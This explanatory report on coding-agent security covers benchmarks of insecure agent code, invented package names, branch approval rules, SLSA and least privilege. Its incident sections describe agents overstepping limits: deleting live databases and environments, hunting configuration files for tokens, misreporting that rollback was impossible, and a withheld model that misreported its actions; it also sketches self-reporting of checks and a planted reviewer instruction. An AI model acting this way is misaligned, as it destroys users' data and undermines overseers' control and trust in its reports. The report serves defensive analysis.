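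Dependency checks read the project's list of outside libraries and its lockfile, which records the exact version of each one. They compare these with public databases of vulnerable and malicious packages. They can't warn about a flaw that nobody has reported, and many can't determine whether the program uses the faulty part of a library.

### A flaw with no pattern

Suppose the team with the login lockout asks an agent for a page where support staff can unlock a customer's account. The agent writes code that takes an account number and resets the count of wrong passwords but does not check that the person sending the request works in support. The code compiles and passes a test in which a support worker unlocks an account. The change contains no secret, no new library and no dangerous function call, so none of the three scanners flags it. An attacker can now reset the count after every fourth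 guess and try passwords indefinitely.

A general-purpose scanner can't come with a rule for who should be able to unlock accounts, because each business decides that for itself. The team could write its own rule requiring all code for support pages to call the function that checks a user's role. This would catch a missing check only on the pages the rule covers, and it would miss a check for the wrong role.

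Human developers make this kind of mistake too. The home automation program Home Assistant once served its error log, which could contain sensitive data, through a route that skipped the login check. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to rebuild this feature without knowing about the flaw. Only Claude Fable 5.1 protected the log, after it read the surrounding code and worked out that the route skipped the check.

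The order of two lines can create a security flaw. In Vyper, a compiler for blockchain programs, storing an array's length before copying its contents let programs write past the end of the array. Haynes (2026) notes in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that every functional test passes with the lines in either order.

### How often agents write insecure code

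The most direct evidence comes from benchmarks that test function and security separately. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from real Python projects. Each task is based on a feature that people wrote with a security flaw before later fixing the flaw. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention security. One set of tests checks that the feature works, and a hidden set checks for the old flaw.

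Compagna and Haynes work for Endor Labs, a security company that runs an extended version with 200 tasks and tells agents to follow security best practices. These are its results for 2026:

| Model (agent) | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% |
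| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 67.6% | 20.1% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Claude Code) | 60.3% | 19.6% | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Claude Code) | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6% |

The last row is from March, as listed in Endor Labs' *AI Code Security Benchmark*, and the first two are from September. In those six months, the best results on security more than tripled. The right-hand column, which is the relevant one for a team that merges whatever passes its functional tests, improved much less. Fable 5.1 even produced working but vulnerable code more often than Fable 5, because it completed many tasks that the older model failed.

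Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* puts the uncertainty in its scores at two to three percentage points, so the top two models are roughly level. The scores also count a solution as a failure if the model recalled the real fix from its training data. Without that rule, Opus 5 would lead Fable 5.1 on security by 46.4% to 41.3%. The harness also affects scores. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Fable 5 reached 29% on security when it ran in another agent, Cursor.

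These rates probably overstate how often agents write insecure code in everyday work, because the benchmark includes only tasks where a human programmer wrote insecure code. The original human code would score zero on security, so the benchmark can show how agents handle known security pitfalls but not whether they make more security mistakes than people.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six models on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Again the instructions never mentioned security. The models produced working code in 73.6 to 91.3% of tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1%. The results differed greatly by type of flaw:

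| Type of flaw | Attempts that were working and secure |
|---|---|
| Memory safety, such as writing past the end of an array | 34.3% |
| Injection of commands or code | 23.9% |
| Access control, such as a missing authorization check | 18.3% |
| Revealing information that should stay private | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues explain that a careful programmer checks array bounds as part of writing good code, but the rules about who may see or do something are often not written down. The agents therefore do worst on flaws that depend on unstated rules, and conventional scanners are also ill-suited to finding such flaws.

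When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities", the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's results that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two of the other three models they retested improved by 16 to 17 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by only 1. The models still almost never inferred which data to withhold. A general reminder is worth including, but a team with a specific rule, such as allowing only support staff to unlock accounts, should state it in the request.

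### What has changed since the early studies

Studies before 2025 mostly tested assistants that suggest a few lines at a time. Kraishan reports that Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions in security-relevant situations were vulnerable. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, people who used an assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), however, the size of this effect varied by task, and the study did not test current agents.

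Models from early 2025 wrote whole applications badly. The best model tested in *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and Chibotaru) got 60% of web applications working, and on average the researchers could exploit more than half of each model's working programs. Agents now complete far more tasks, and they can read the rest of the project and test what they write. This can prevent a flaw, as the Home Assistant example shows, but it also lets agents copy bad practices from existing code.

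*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one in which it was vulnerable. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw 91% of the time when the similar code was secure and 42% of the time when it was vulnerable. Across five models, the average drop was 35.4 percentage points. The effect was much weaker for web applications placed next to unrelated ones. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

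Warning the agents not to copy bugs reduced but did not eliminate the difference in the C and C++ projects. Agents can therefore copy a flaw that the scanners missed into new code, which gives teams a new reason to fix old code.

### What a security smell shows

A security smell is a pattern that suggests risk, whether or not anyone could exploit it. Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, looked for smells in 16,112 file changes from 4,022 agent pull requests and found at least one in 38.9% of the pull requests. Two language models did the labelling. Compared with a sample that people had checked, about 91% of their labels were correct, and they found about 78% of the smells. The 8,701 smells fell into six categories:

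| Category | Example | Smells |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Installing a tool without fixing its version | 7,160 |
| Excessive privilege | Running a container as administrator | 835 |
| Secrets | A password written into the code | 294 |
| Weak configuration | Leaving debug mode on | 163 |
| Open network access | Accepting connections from anywhere | 153 |
| Unencrypted traffic | Disabling encryption checks | 96 |

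Sakib and colleagues selected high-risk files, such as CI settings, infrastructure files and shell scripts, so the 38.9% applies only to those. Most of the smells are also fairly remote risks. For example, if a CI file always fetches the latest version of a build tool, an attacker who takes over the tool's project could run code with the CI system's credentials at the next build. An outsider can't exploit that line without first taking over the project, whereas anyone who finds a working password in a public repository can use it immediately.

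Most of the secrets were harmless. Of the 272 that the researchers confirmed as correctly labelled, only 74 were genuine credentials, and people had introduced 67.6% of those. This doesn't show that people are more careless than agents, since they may handle credentials more often. Sakib and colleagues conclude that automated and human review missed 60 of the 74, or 81.1%, before the code was merged. However, their chart labels those 60 "silently removed", so somebody may have noticed some of them without leaving a comment. Deleting a secret later is not enough, because it stays in the project's history and can still be used until someone replaces the credential.

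Other studies differ on whether agents produce more smells than people. In popular public projects, Kraishan found them in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. *SWE-chat* (2026), which recorded developers' sessions with coding agents, found that commits written almost entirely by agents added flaws detected by the scanner Semgrep at about 3.8 times the rate of human-only commits. Popular projects may attract more careful users or simpler tasks, while SWE-chat also includes work that may never have been reviewed. Agents also remove existing problems. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the scanner Bandit had findings in 49 of 322 merged pull requests. All 49 removed at least one existing finding, and 22 added no new ones.

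A count of smells can greatly overestimate or underestimate the number of exploitable flaws. Thousands of unfixed versions may never lead to an attack, while the unlock page would add nothing to the count. The count could also fall because agents have learned to avoid the patterns scanners detect, without getting better at access control. To measure exploitable flaws, researchers have to attack the running program, as the security tests in these benchmarks do.

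### Libraries that do not exist

Language models sometimes name a library that does not exist. An attacker can register the invented name and upload malicious code, which runs when a developer or agent installs the library. This attack is called slopsquatting.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming requests each and checked the libraries they named against PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of invented libraries. In 2024, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so open models have improved most. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models.

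Attackers have so far made little use of the package names that models invent. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months. Churilov found evidence of malware in one of them but did not inspect most of the others. If 4% of package mentions are invented and 1% of invented names get registered, about one mention in 2,500 leads to a newly registered package, and probably few of those are malicious. The figure could be higher if attackers choose the names that models invent most often. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had once belonged to malware, which the registries later removed.

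Registries limit the harm by blocking some names. PyPI prohibits a list of names and treats different spellings of a name as the same, while npm replaces removed malware with harmless placeholders. Some npm names begin with an organisation's prefix, which outsiders can't use. PyPI's security team told Churilov that, despite these rules, anyone could register 41 of the names from an earlier list.

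A lockfile helps because a build that follows it installs only the versions listed there, and usually checks that their contents have not changed. If an agent writes an invented package name into the code but does not install the package, the build fails. But an agent that installs the package will normally add it to the lockfile too, and any malicious code in the package may run on the agent's machine before there is a pull request to scan. A team can reduce this risk by letting agents install only approved packages, or only those that have been public for some weeks.

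Checking that a library exists does not catch every invented name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Churilov's models had no access to tools, so an agent that searches a registry before choosing a library might invent fewer names.

### AI that finds and repairs flaws

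AI tools can also look for flaws that ordinary scanners miss, because they can reason about what a program is for. When Sun and colleagues had agents review their own vulnerable code just after writing it, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time, so many of these flaws were avoidable. The agents reviewed only vulnerable code, however, so the result does not show how many false alarms they would raise on sound code.

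Searching a whole project is harder. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* measures how well models find flaws in application code. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest combined score for precision and recall, 35.58, and its run took over three and a half hours and cost about $56. *CWE-bench* (2026) tested whether eleven agents could find and repair flaws in real projects without being told what was wrong or where. No agent was best for every language or type of weakness.

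Some tools now attack new code before anyone reviews it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a system that attacks an agent's patch and checks whether the attack worked. If it did, the system returns the attack to the agent, which can revise the patch, for up to five rounds. This raised security in every reported combination of agent and model and left functionality mostly intact. A successful attack shows that the flaw is exploitable, which avoids the main weakness of a smell. But the tool needs a definition of a violation, so it could still miss the flaw in the unlock page if nobody has stated who may use the page.

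Until such checks are reliable, people have to sort the secure patches from the vulnerable ones. In Endor Labs' test, Fable 5.1 produced 156 working patches for $672, and 67 of them were secure. Haynes estimates that an engineer paid $100 an hour would take half an hour to review each patch, which would cost $7,800 in total. Each secure patch would then cost about $126, including $10 for the model. Endor Labs sells security tools and so has an interest in making review look expensive, but even at five minutes a patch, review would cost $1,300, nearly twice as much as the model.

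## Protected branches and who counts as an approver

A team that wants a person to check every patch can protect its main branch so that changes need approval. The hosting service can confirm that an account with the right permissions submitted an approval, but not that a person was using the account or understood the code. This rarely mattered when each account belonged to one person who used it by hand. An agent may have its own account or work through somebody else's, so a patch submitted from one account and approved from another may not have involved two people.

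### What the rules check

GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes the conditions an administrator can set. Agents complicate most of them:

| Rule | What GitHub verifies | What can go wrong with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Required approvals | Enough accounts with write permission have approved | An agent may control one of the accounts |
| Code owners | A listed owner of the changed file has approved | The owner may have asked the agent for the change |
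| Dismissal of old approvals | The change is the same as when reviewers approved it | Frequent new versions require repeated approvals |
| Approval of the last push | Someone other than the last uploader has approved | The last uploader may be an agent working for the approver |
| Required checks | Each named check has reported success | An agent with write permission may be able to report success itself |
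| Bypass list | The account is on the list of exemptions | The list may include an agent |

Suppose a colleague approves the login change, and the author's agent then uploads a new version to fix a failing test. If the team has a rule that dismisses old approvals, the colleague has to approve again. Otherwise, the new code can merge with only the approval given to the old code. An agent that uploads ten small corrections could require ten approvals, which gives a busy team a reason to turn the rule off.

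On GitHub, any person or program with write permission can set the result of a required check, unless the administrator accepts results only from a particular app. An agent that can't make a test pass could therefore report the test as passed. A reviewer who requests changes blocks the merge, but if that reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the objection. Teams can prevent both in the settings.

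GitHub treats its own coding agent, Copilot, like an outside contributor to an open-source project. A person has to click a button before CI starts, because CI jobs may have access to passwords and tokens. The approval step slows the agent down, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that removes it.

Bypass lists exempt chosen roles, teams or apps from a set of rules. When GitHub (2023) released the current system, its example was a set of rules named "Bots and Friends", which let a bot skip the status checks. A second set still required a pull request and stopped everyone, including the bot, from deleting branches. Skipping the checks may be reasonable for a bot that only updates version numbers, but a coding agent with the same exemption could merge code that fails its tests.

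Many teams also use automatic merging, which merges a pull request as soon as it meets every rule. Nobody has to look at it again before it merges, so the approval may be a person's last chance to stop the change.

### One developer, two accounts

Suppose a developer asks an agent to write the account lockout. The agent writes it and opens a pull request under a bot account, and the same developer reads the code and approves it. The author and approver are different accounts, so the pull request satisfies a rule requiring one approval. But only one person has looked at the change, and that person also decided what to build. If the developer didn't consider that strangers could lock customers out, no colleague has had a chance to raise the problem.

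The developer's review can still catch the agent's slips, and the developer may read the code more critically than if they had written it themselves. However, the approval rule used to guarantee that at least two people had seen a change, and here it guarantees only one.

Long before coding agents, security engineers knew that a person could dishonestly propose a change from one account and approve it from another. *Threats and mitigations*, a list of attacks on software projects, includes this attack. A developer with an agent can do the same thing openly, perhaps without realising that it defeats the approval rule.

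GitHub has closed this gap for Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for a change does not count. GitHub can enforce this because it runs the agent and knows who made the request. If an agent runs elsewhere under an ordinary bot account, the host may have no record of who instructed it.

How many people see a change depends on which accounts the agents use:

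| Who opens the pull request | Who approves it | Satisfies a one-approval rule? | People besides the requester who must look |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with a bot account | The developer who asked for it | Yes | None |
| Copilot | The developer who asked for it | No | Not yet mergeable |
| Copilot | A colleague | Yes | One |
| An agent using the developer's account | A colleague | Yes | One |
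| An agent using the developer's account | An agent using a colleague's account | Yes | None |
| An agent using the developer's account | An AI reviewer with permission to approve | Yes | None |

When an agent uses the developer's own account, the record of who wrote the code is less accurate, but the review can be better. GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, so a colleague has to approve them. A team that moves its agents to bot accounts to keep clearer records may accidentally let developers approve their own agents' pull requests without a colleague's review, unless it also requires another approval.

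Bot accounts could also weaken the rule about the last push. A developer could add code to the agent's branch, ask the agent to push a trivial correction, and then approve the whole change. The last push would be the bot's, so the rule as GitHub describes it would not stop the developer's approval.

In many public projects, people don't need a second account to merge their own work. *Merged, Not Measured* compared agents' pull requests with people's in the same repositories. Of the human pull requests that nobody else had approved, 61% were merged, 88% of them by their own author. Only 12% of unapproved agent pull requests were merged. Once someone other than the author had approved a change, merge rates were nearly the same, at 95% for agents and 96% for people.

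The type of account that opens a pull request can matter more than the code in it. In the crewAI project, other contributors approved 31 of 283 agent pull requests and 205 of 284 human ones. An agent proposed deleting two lines of crewAI's code to make the program faster, but nobody approved the change. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved that change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. The contributors may have trusted the developer more, or they may not have been watching the agent's pull requests.

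### When an agent submits the approval

*Who Approved This?* (2026) studied a financial technology startup where agents opened, approved and merged pull requests through people's accounts. It found approvals by agents by comparing GitHub's records with transcripts of the agents' sessions. A merged pull request passed the study's approval test if an account other than the author's had approved it before the merge. An approval that an agent submits through a colleague's account passes this test, just as the colleague's own approval would.

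The researchers searched the transcripts for every form of approval or merge command they could find, including scripts that looped through a series of pull request numbers. They checked 15 of the approval matches by hand, and all were correct. But a matching command doesn't show who made the decision. A developer may have read the code carefully and then told the agent to submit the approval, which would differ little from clicking the button, so the matches don't show how many approvals were made without a human decision. GitHub's record of an approval shows even less, because it names only the account that submitted it.

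A company can also let an AI reviewer approve changes openly. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that Copilot's approval can count towards the required number of approvals. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain repositories and file paths. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they do a person's. The announcement mentions no limit based on who or what wrote the change.

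GitHub explains that Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review so that teams can test new instructions before merging them. A pull request can therefore change the instructions its own reviewer follows, which matters more now that Copilot's approval can count. An agent that edits the login code could also add a line telling reviewers to treat login changes as routine. A team that lets Copilot approve code should keep the instruction files off the list of paths it may approve.

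Monperrus would go further and replace human approval of most changes with a sign-off by agents, based on test coverage, security scans, style reports and a record of the agents' reasoning. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. One argument for this proposal is that some human approvals already add little. Orosz, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reports hearing from developers whose colleagues approve a change if the AI reviewer has no real comments. An openly automated approval would at least accurately record what happened. But it would also remove the chance that a colleague reads the code and provides the independent human judgement that the rule was meant to secure.

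### How security standards count an agent

Separation of duties began in accounting, where a company might not let the employee who requests a payment also authorise it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the rule now appears in general security standards, including control AC-5 in NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue from the US standards institute. It also warns that if agents can approve one another's requests, the separation is only nominal.

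SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of standards for protecting software from tampering, is more specific about who counts as an approver. SLSA's *Source* defines a "trusted person" as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. At Level 4, the highest, two trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Both must agree to the final version, so late corrections need review too.

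Under this definition, the developer who approves the bot's pull request is the only trusted person involved, so the change fails Level 4. One colleague's approval of a Copilot pull request is not enough either, because Copilot uploaded the change and is not a person. The developer or another colleague would also have to review it. A team that wants to meet Level 4 should therefore require two human approvals for changes that agents upload, and count the requester's review as one of them only if the requester has read the code.

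If the agent uses the developer's account, the same change appears to pass Level 4 with one colleague's approval, because GitHub's records name two people. The standard can't prevent this if the host can't tell who is using an account.

SLSA also allows exceptions for a "trusted robot", which may merge changes that two people have not reviewed. Its examples are programs that copy code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates outside libraries. A trusted robot works in explicitly defined contexts, and no single party can influence its identity or codebase. Coding agents fit this description poorly, because one developer can ask them for almost anything. But the definition does not mention the instructions a robot receives, so a company could argue that its agent qualifies if no single employee can alter the agent's code. This reading would follow the wording but defeat the purpose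 of Level 4, which is to stop one person from changing the software alone.

Even review by two real people only approximates independent review. SLSA's *Source integrity threats* describes "two trusted persons" as a proxy and leaves collusion between them outside the standard. Two colleagues who let their agents approve each other's work may intend no harm, but their approval records would look the same as those of two careful reviewers.

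### Keeping a record of who did what

After a failure, a team needs to know who asked for the change, which agent wrote it, and who decided to merge it. Since April 2026, Copilot's cloud agent has signed each commit it makes, which lets GitHub confirm that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. Before then, the agent could not work in repositories that require signed commits (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026). A signature helps identify the author, but it is not evidence that the code is good or that anyone has read it.

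Agents that run on a developer's computer often leave only a line in the commit message naming the agent as a co-author. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* argues that this line is weak evidence, because a tool can change it without the developer noticing and because it is meant to credit people. The paper recommends a separate label, such as the one the Linux kernel project uses alongside its rule that only humans may sign off on a contribution.

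Missing labels are even harder to interpret. At the financial technology startup, engineers also used agents for pull requests with no label, so *Who Approved This?* classed these as "unmarked" rather than human-written. The session transcripts showed more about who had done what, but developers may be able to edit or delete them on their own machines. SLSA requires the hosting system to create its records at the time of the change and protect them from tampering. A reliable audit needs both the transcripts and the protected records, because a tamper-proof record of an approval can still name a person who never saw the code.

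The TODO Group (2026), an organisation for companies' open-source offices, describes OpenFab, a tool that combines the two. It turns a request into a specification with machine-checkable criteria, checks the code against them, and produces a signed record of how the code was produced. Before a merge, it can also require approval from a minimum number of people in a named group, such as two out of five. This prevents authors from merging their own changes and leaves evidence of the review. But if an agent can use the approvers' credentials, the signed record may still be wrong about who approved the change.

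### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon reportedly responded to a series of failures by requiring a more senior approver for some changes. Its retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week, and during one, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Amazon said this outage involved an erroneous software deployment.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note for a meeting about the failures on March 10. The note mentioned a "trend of incidents" in recent months that affected large parts of the system, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also said best practices and safeguards for new uses of generative AI were not yet fully established. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, asked engineers to attend the normally optional meeting. According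 to the newspaper, he wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the newspaper saw two versions of the document, and that somebody had removed the reference to generative AI before the meeting. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail site.

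Amazon published a rebuttal on March 11 (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*). It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI were false. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It is therefore unclear whether the sign-off rule ever took effect, although several later commentators treated it as fact.

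In Amazon's account of the one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless describes the cause as unrelated to AI and blames systems that let a user's error have a broader effect than it should have. Both explanations can be true, since bad advice can cause a mistake and weak limits can make it worse. But the rebuttal does not address the briefing note's description of a trend over several months rather than one week's incidents.

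NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of its most important systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. This may explain part of the disagreement, because if the requirement applied to everyone who changed those systems, Amazon could accurately deny having introduced a rule specifically for engineers who use AI.

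A rule based on a system's importance would also be easier to enforce. GitHub can require approval from a particular team when a change affects certain files, so a company could make senior engineers approve all edits to its checkout code. But GitHub's branch rules don't detect AI assistance, and an engineer in a hurry has a reason not to mention it. If Amazon is right that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, a sign-off rule limited to such code would not have prevented any. A broader rule that covered AI advice might have helped, because a senior engineer would have been more likely to know that the wiki was out of date.

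Supporters of senior sign-off see it as a check on inexperienced engineers who trust AI too much. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, suggests that this excessive trust may have contributed to the outages. Orosz also argues that engineers are responsible for what their agents do, just as an engineer who deploys a bad edit can't blame the text editor. A sign-off rule makes a second engineer share that responsibility. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, legal compliance or customer experience.

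The main objection is that senior engineers are scarce. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that the rule would add work for a team already reduced by layoffs. Amazon had cut more than 30,000 jobs since October 2025. Some of its engineers had told the Financial Times that the cuts left them with more urgent incidents to handle each day, though Amazon denied that the cuts caused the increase in outages.

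Such a rule could quickly cause delays for the team in the earlier example, which receives 40 pull requests a week and can review 50. If ten engineers share the writing and reviewing equally, and three of them are senior, the senior engineers can review 15 pull requests a week. The other seven write 28, and if they use AI for three quarters of them, 21 need senior approval. The backlog would grow by six a week, even though the team as a whole has time to spare. If the rule covered only the most critical third of those 21 changes, the senior engineers would have seven to approve and could review eight others.

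## Least privilege for agents

Approval rules, including Amazon's disputed one, control only what enters the shared code. An agent runs commands before it opens a pull request, and those commands take effect at once, so the main safeguard at that stage is least privilege. If the agent writing the login lockout can reach the live customer database, one wrong command could delete every account before there is any code to review.

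### What an agent inherits

Developers often run agents on their own computers, where the operating system treats the agent's commands as the developer's. Unless something restricts the agent, it can use saved cloud logins and read the developer's files, including keys and access tokens in configuration files. For example, a settings file may still contain a live database password that a colleague gave the developer to fix an urgent fault. The developer may not have used it since, but an agent that can't connect to the test database may search the settings for another way in and find the password.

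*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent at Anthropic that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour: the agent pursues the user's goal by taking steps the user would not have approved. The post also lists honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test resource. Outsiders can steer an agent too, and a model could in theory pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic was not seeing models do this in practice when it wrote the post.

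Companies have long given staff more access than they need, with tolerable results. Most people know what "production" means and hesitate before deleting anything there. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, argues that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift, and often misjudges how much a command will affect. A person who makes a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. Abdelwahab works for Railway, a hosting company where an agent had just deleted a customer's database, so Railway had a reason to emphasise the agent's part.

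Speed makes broad permissions more dangerous even if agents are as careful as people. The expected damage over a period is

D = a × h × L,

where a is the number of actions, h is the share that are harmful, and L is the average loss from a harmful one. Suppose one command in 100,000 is a destructive mistake. A developer who types 50 commands a day makes one about every eight working years. A group of agents that runs 2,000 commands a day makes one every 50 days. Least privilege reduces L, and it works even when the agent has misread the task.

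### The Kiro incident at Amazon

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder adds that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

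Amazon disputes much of this. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It attributes the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a manual command. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that, according to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times also described a second outage involving AI tools, but Amazon says it never happened.

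Amazon is right that the permissions mattered more than the tool, because Kiro's command would have failed if the engineer's role had not included the right to delete a production environment. But a person making the same changes by hand would probably have been less likely to start by deleting everything, so the excess permission may have done no harm until an agent used it. "User error" is also a strange description if the engineer did only what the system allowed. Amazon has since required peer review for production access, which adds the second person who was missing in December.

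### The Replit deletion

On Replit, people build and run applications by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an application. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran the destructive commands anyway after some database queries came back empty. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent later said it had panicked and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". That explanation is just more text from the model, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would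 not work, but he tried one and recovered the data.

The agent needed to be denied permission to write to the live database. At the time, Replit applications used a single database for both development and real customers, which Lemkin had not realised, so the agent could not test anything without access to live data. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Text can influence which command a model chooses but can't stop the command from running. To enforce the freeze, the platform would have had to withdraw the agent's write permission until the freeze ended.

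Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. According to Replit's documentation, a later design lets the agent read production data through a read-only copy. The agent can still use this copy to investigate a customer's problem, but a mistaken delete command would fail.

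### Further deletions in 2026

Separating the test and live databases doesn't protect the live one if the agent can find credentials for both. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When its credentials did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. The founder, Jeremy Crane, described 30 hours of disruption before Railway restored the data.

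The agent had found a Railway token on the user's machine. Abdelwahab explains that the token was long-lived and gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or one environment within it. With a token limited to staging, the command to delete a production volume would have failed. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious.

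Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface. Crane told Leib that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*). It could not have done this if its session had held only the test database's password. In September, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are folders that lead to other folders. A program that follows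 a junction while deleting can erase files outside the folder it was meant to delete. The agent had no limit on where it could delete files.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage. The count also can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many sessions ended well or how many failures stayed private.

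### Models that exceed their task

A newer model is not necessarily better at staying within its authorised scope. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of whether it stayed within the authorised scope of a task and how it reported the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The model had been due to power Codex the following month.

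OpenAI caught the problem before release, but a team that had set its agents' permissions based on the previous model's behavior could not have known from the version number that the new model was more likely to overstep. The second evaluation also matters because if an agent omits an action from its report, the developer may not know there is anything to repair.

Models already in use overstep as well. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a shared computing cluster and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. When a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", it tried to delete someone else's job because that one had the most similar name. These examples don't show how often agents overstep, but they come from a company whose staff know the model unusually well.

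### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox sets limits before the agent starts. In Claude Code, the operating system limits which files a command can reach and which network connections it can make, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. These limits don't depend on the model's judgement. For the login lockout, the agent might be able to change files in the project folder and download approved libraries, but not read the developer's cloud keys. Such a sandbox should also have contained the September deletion, provided that it checked each file's real location instead of relying on the junction's path.

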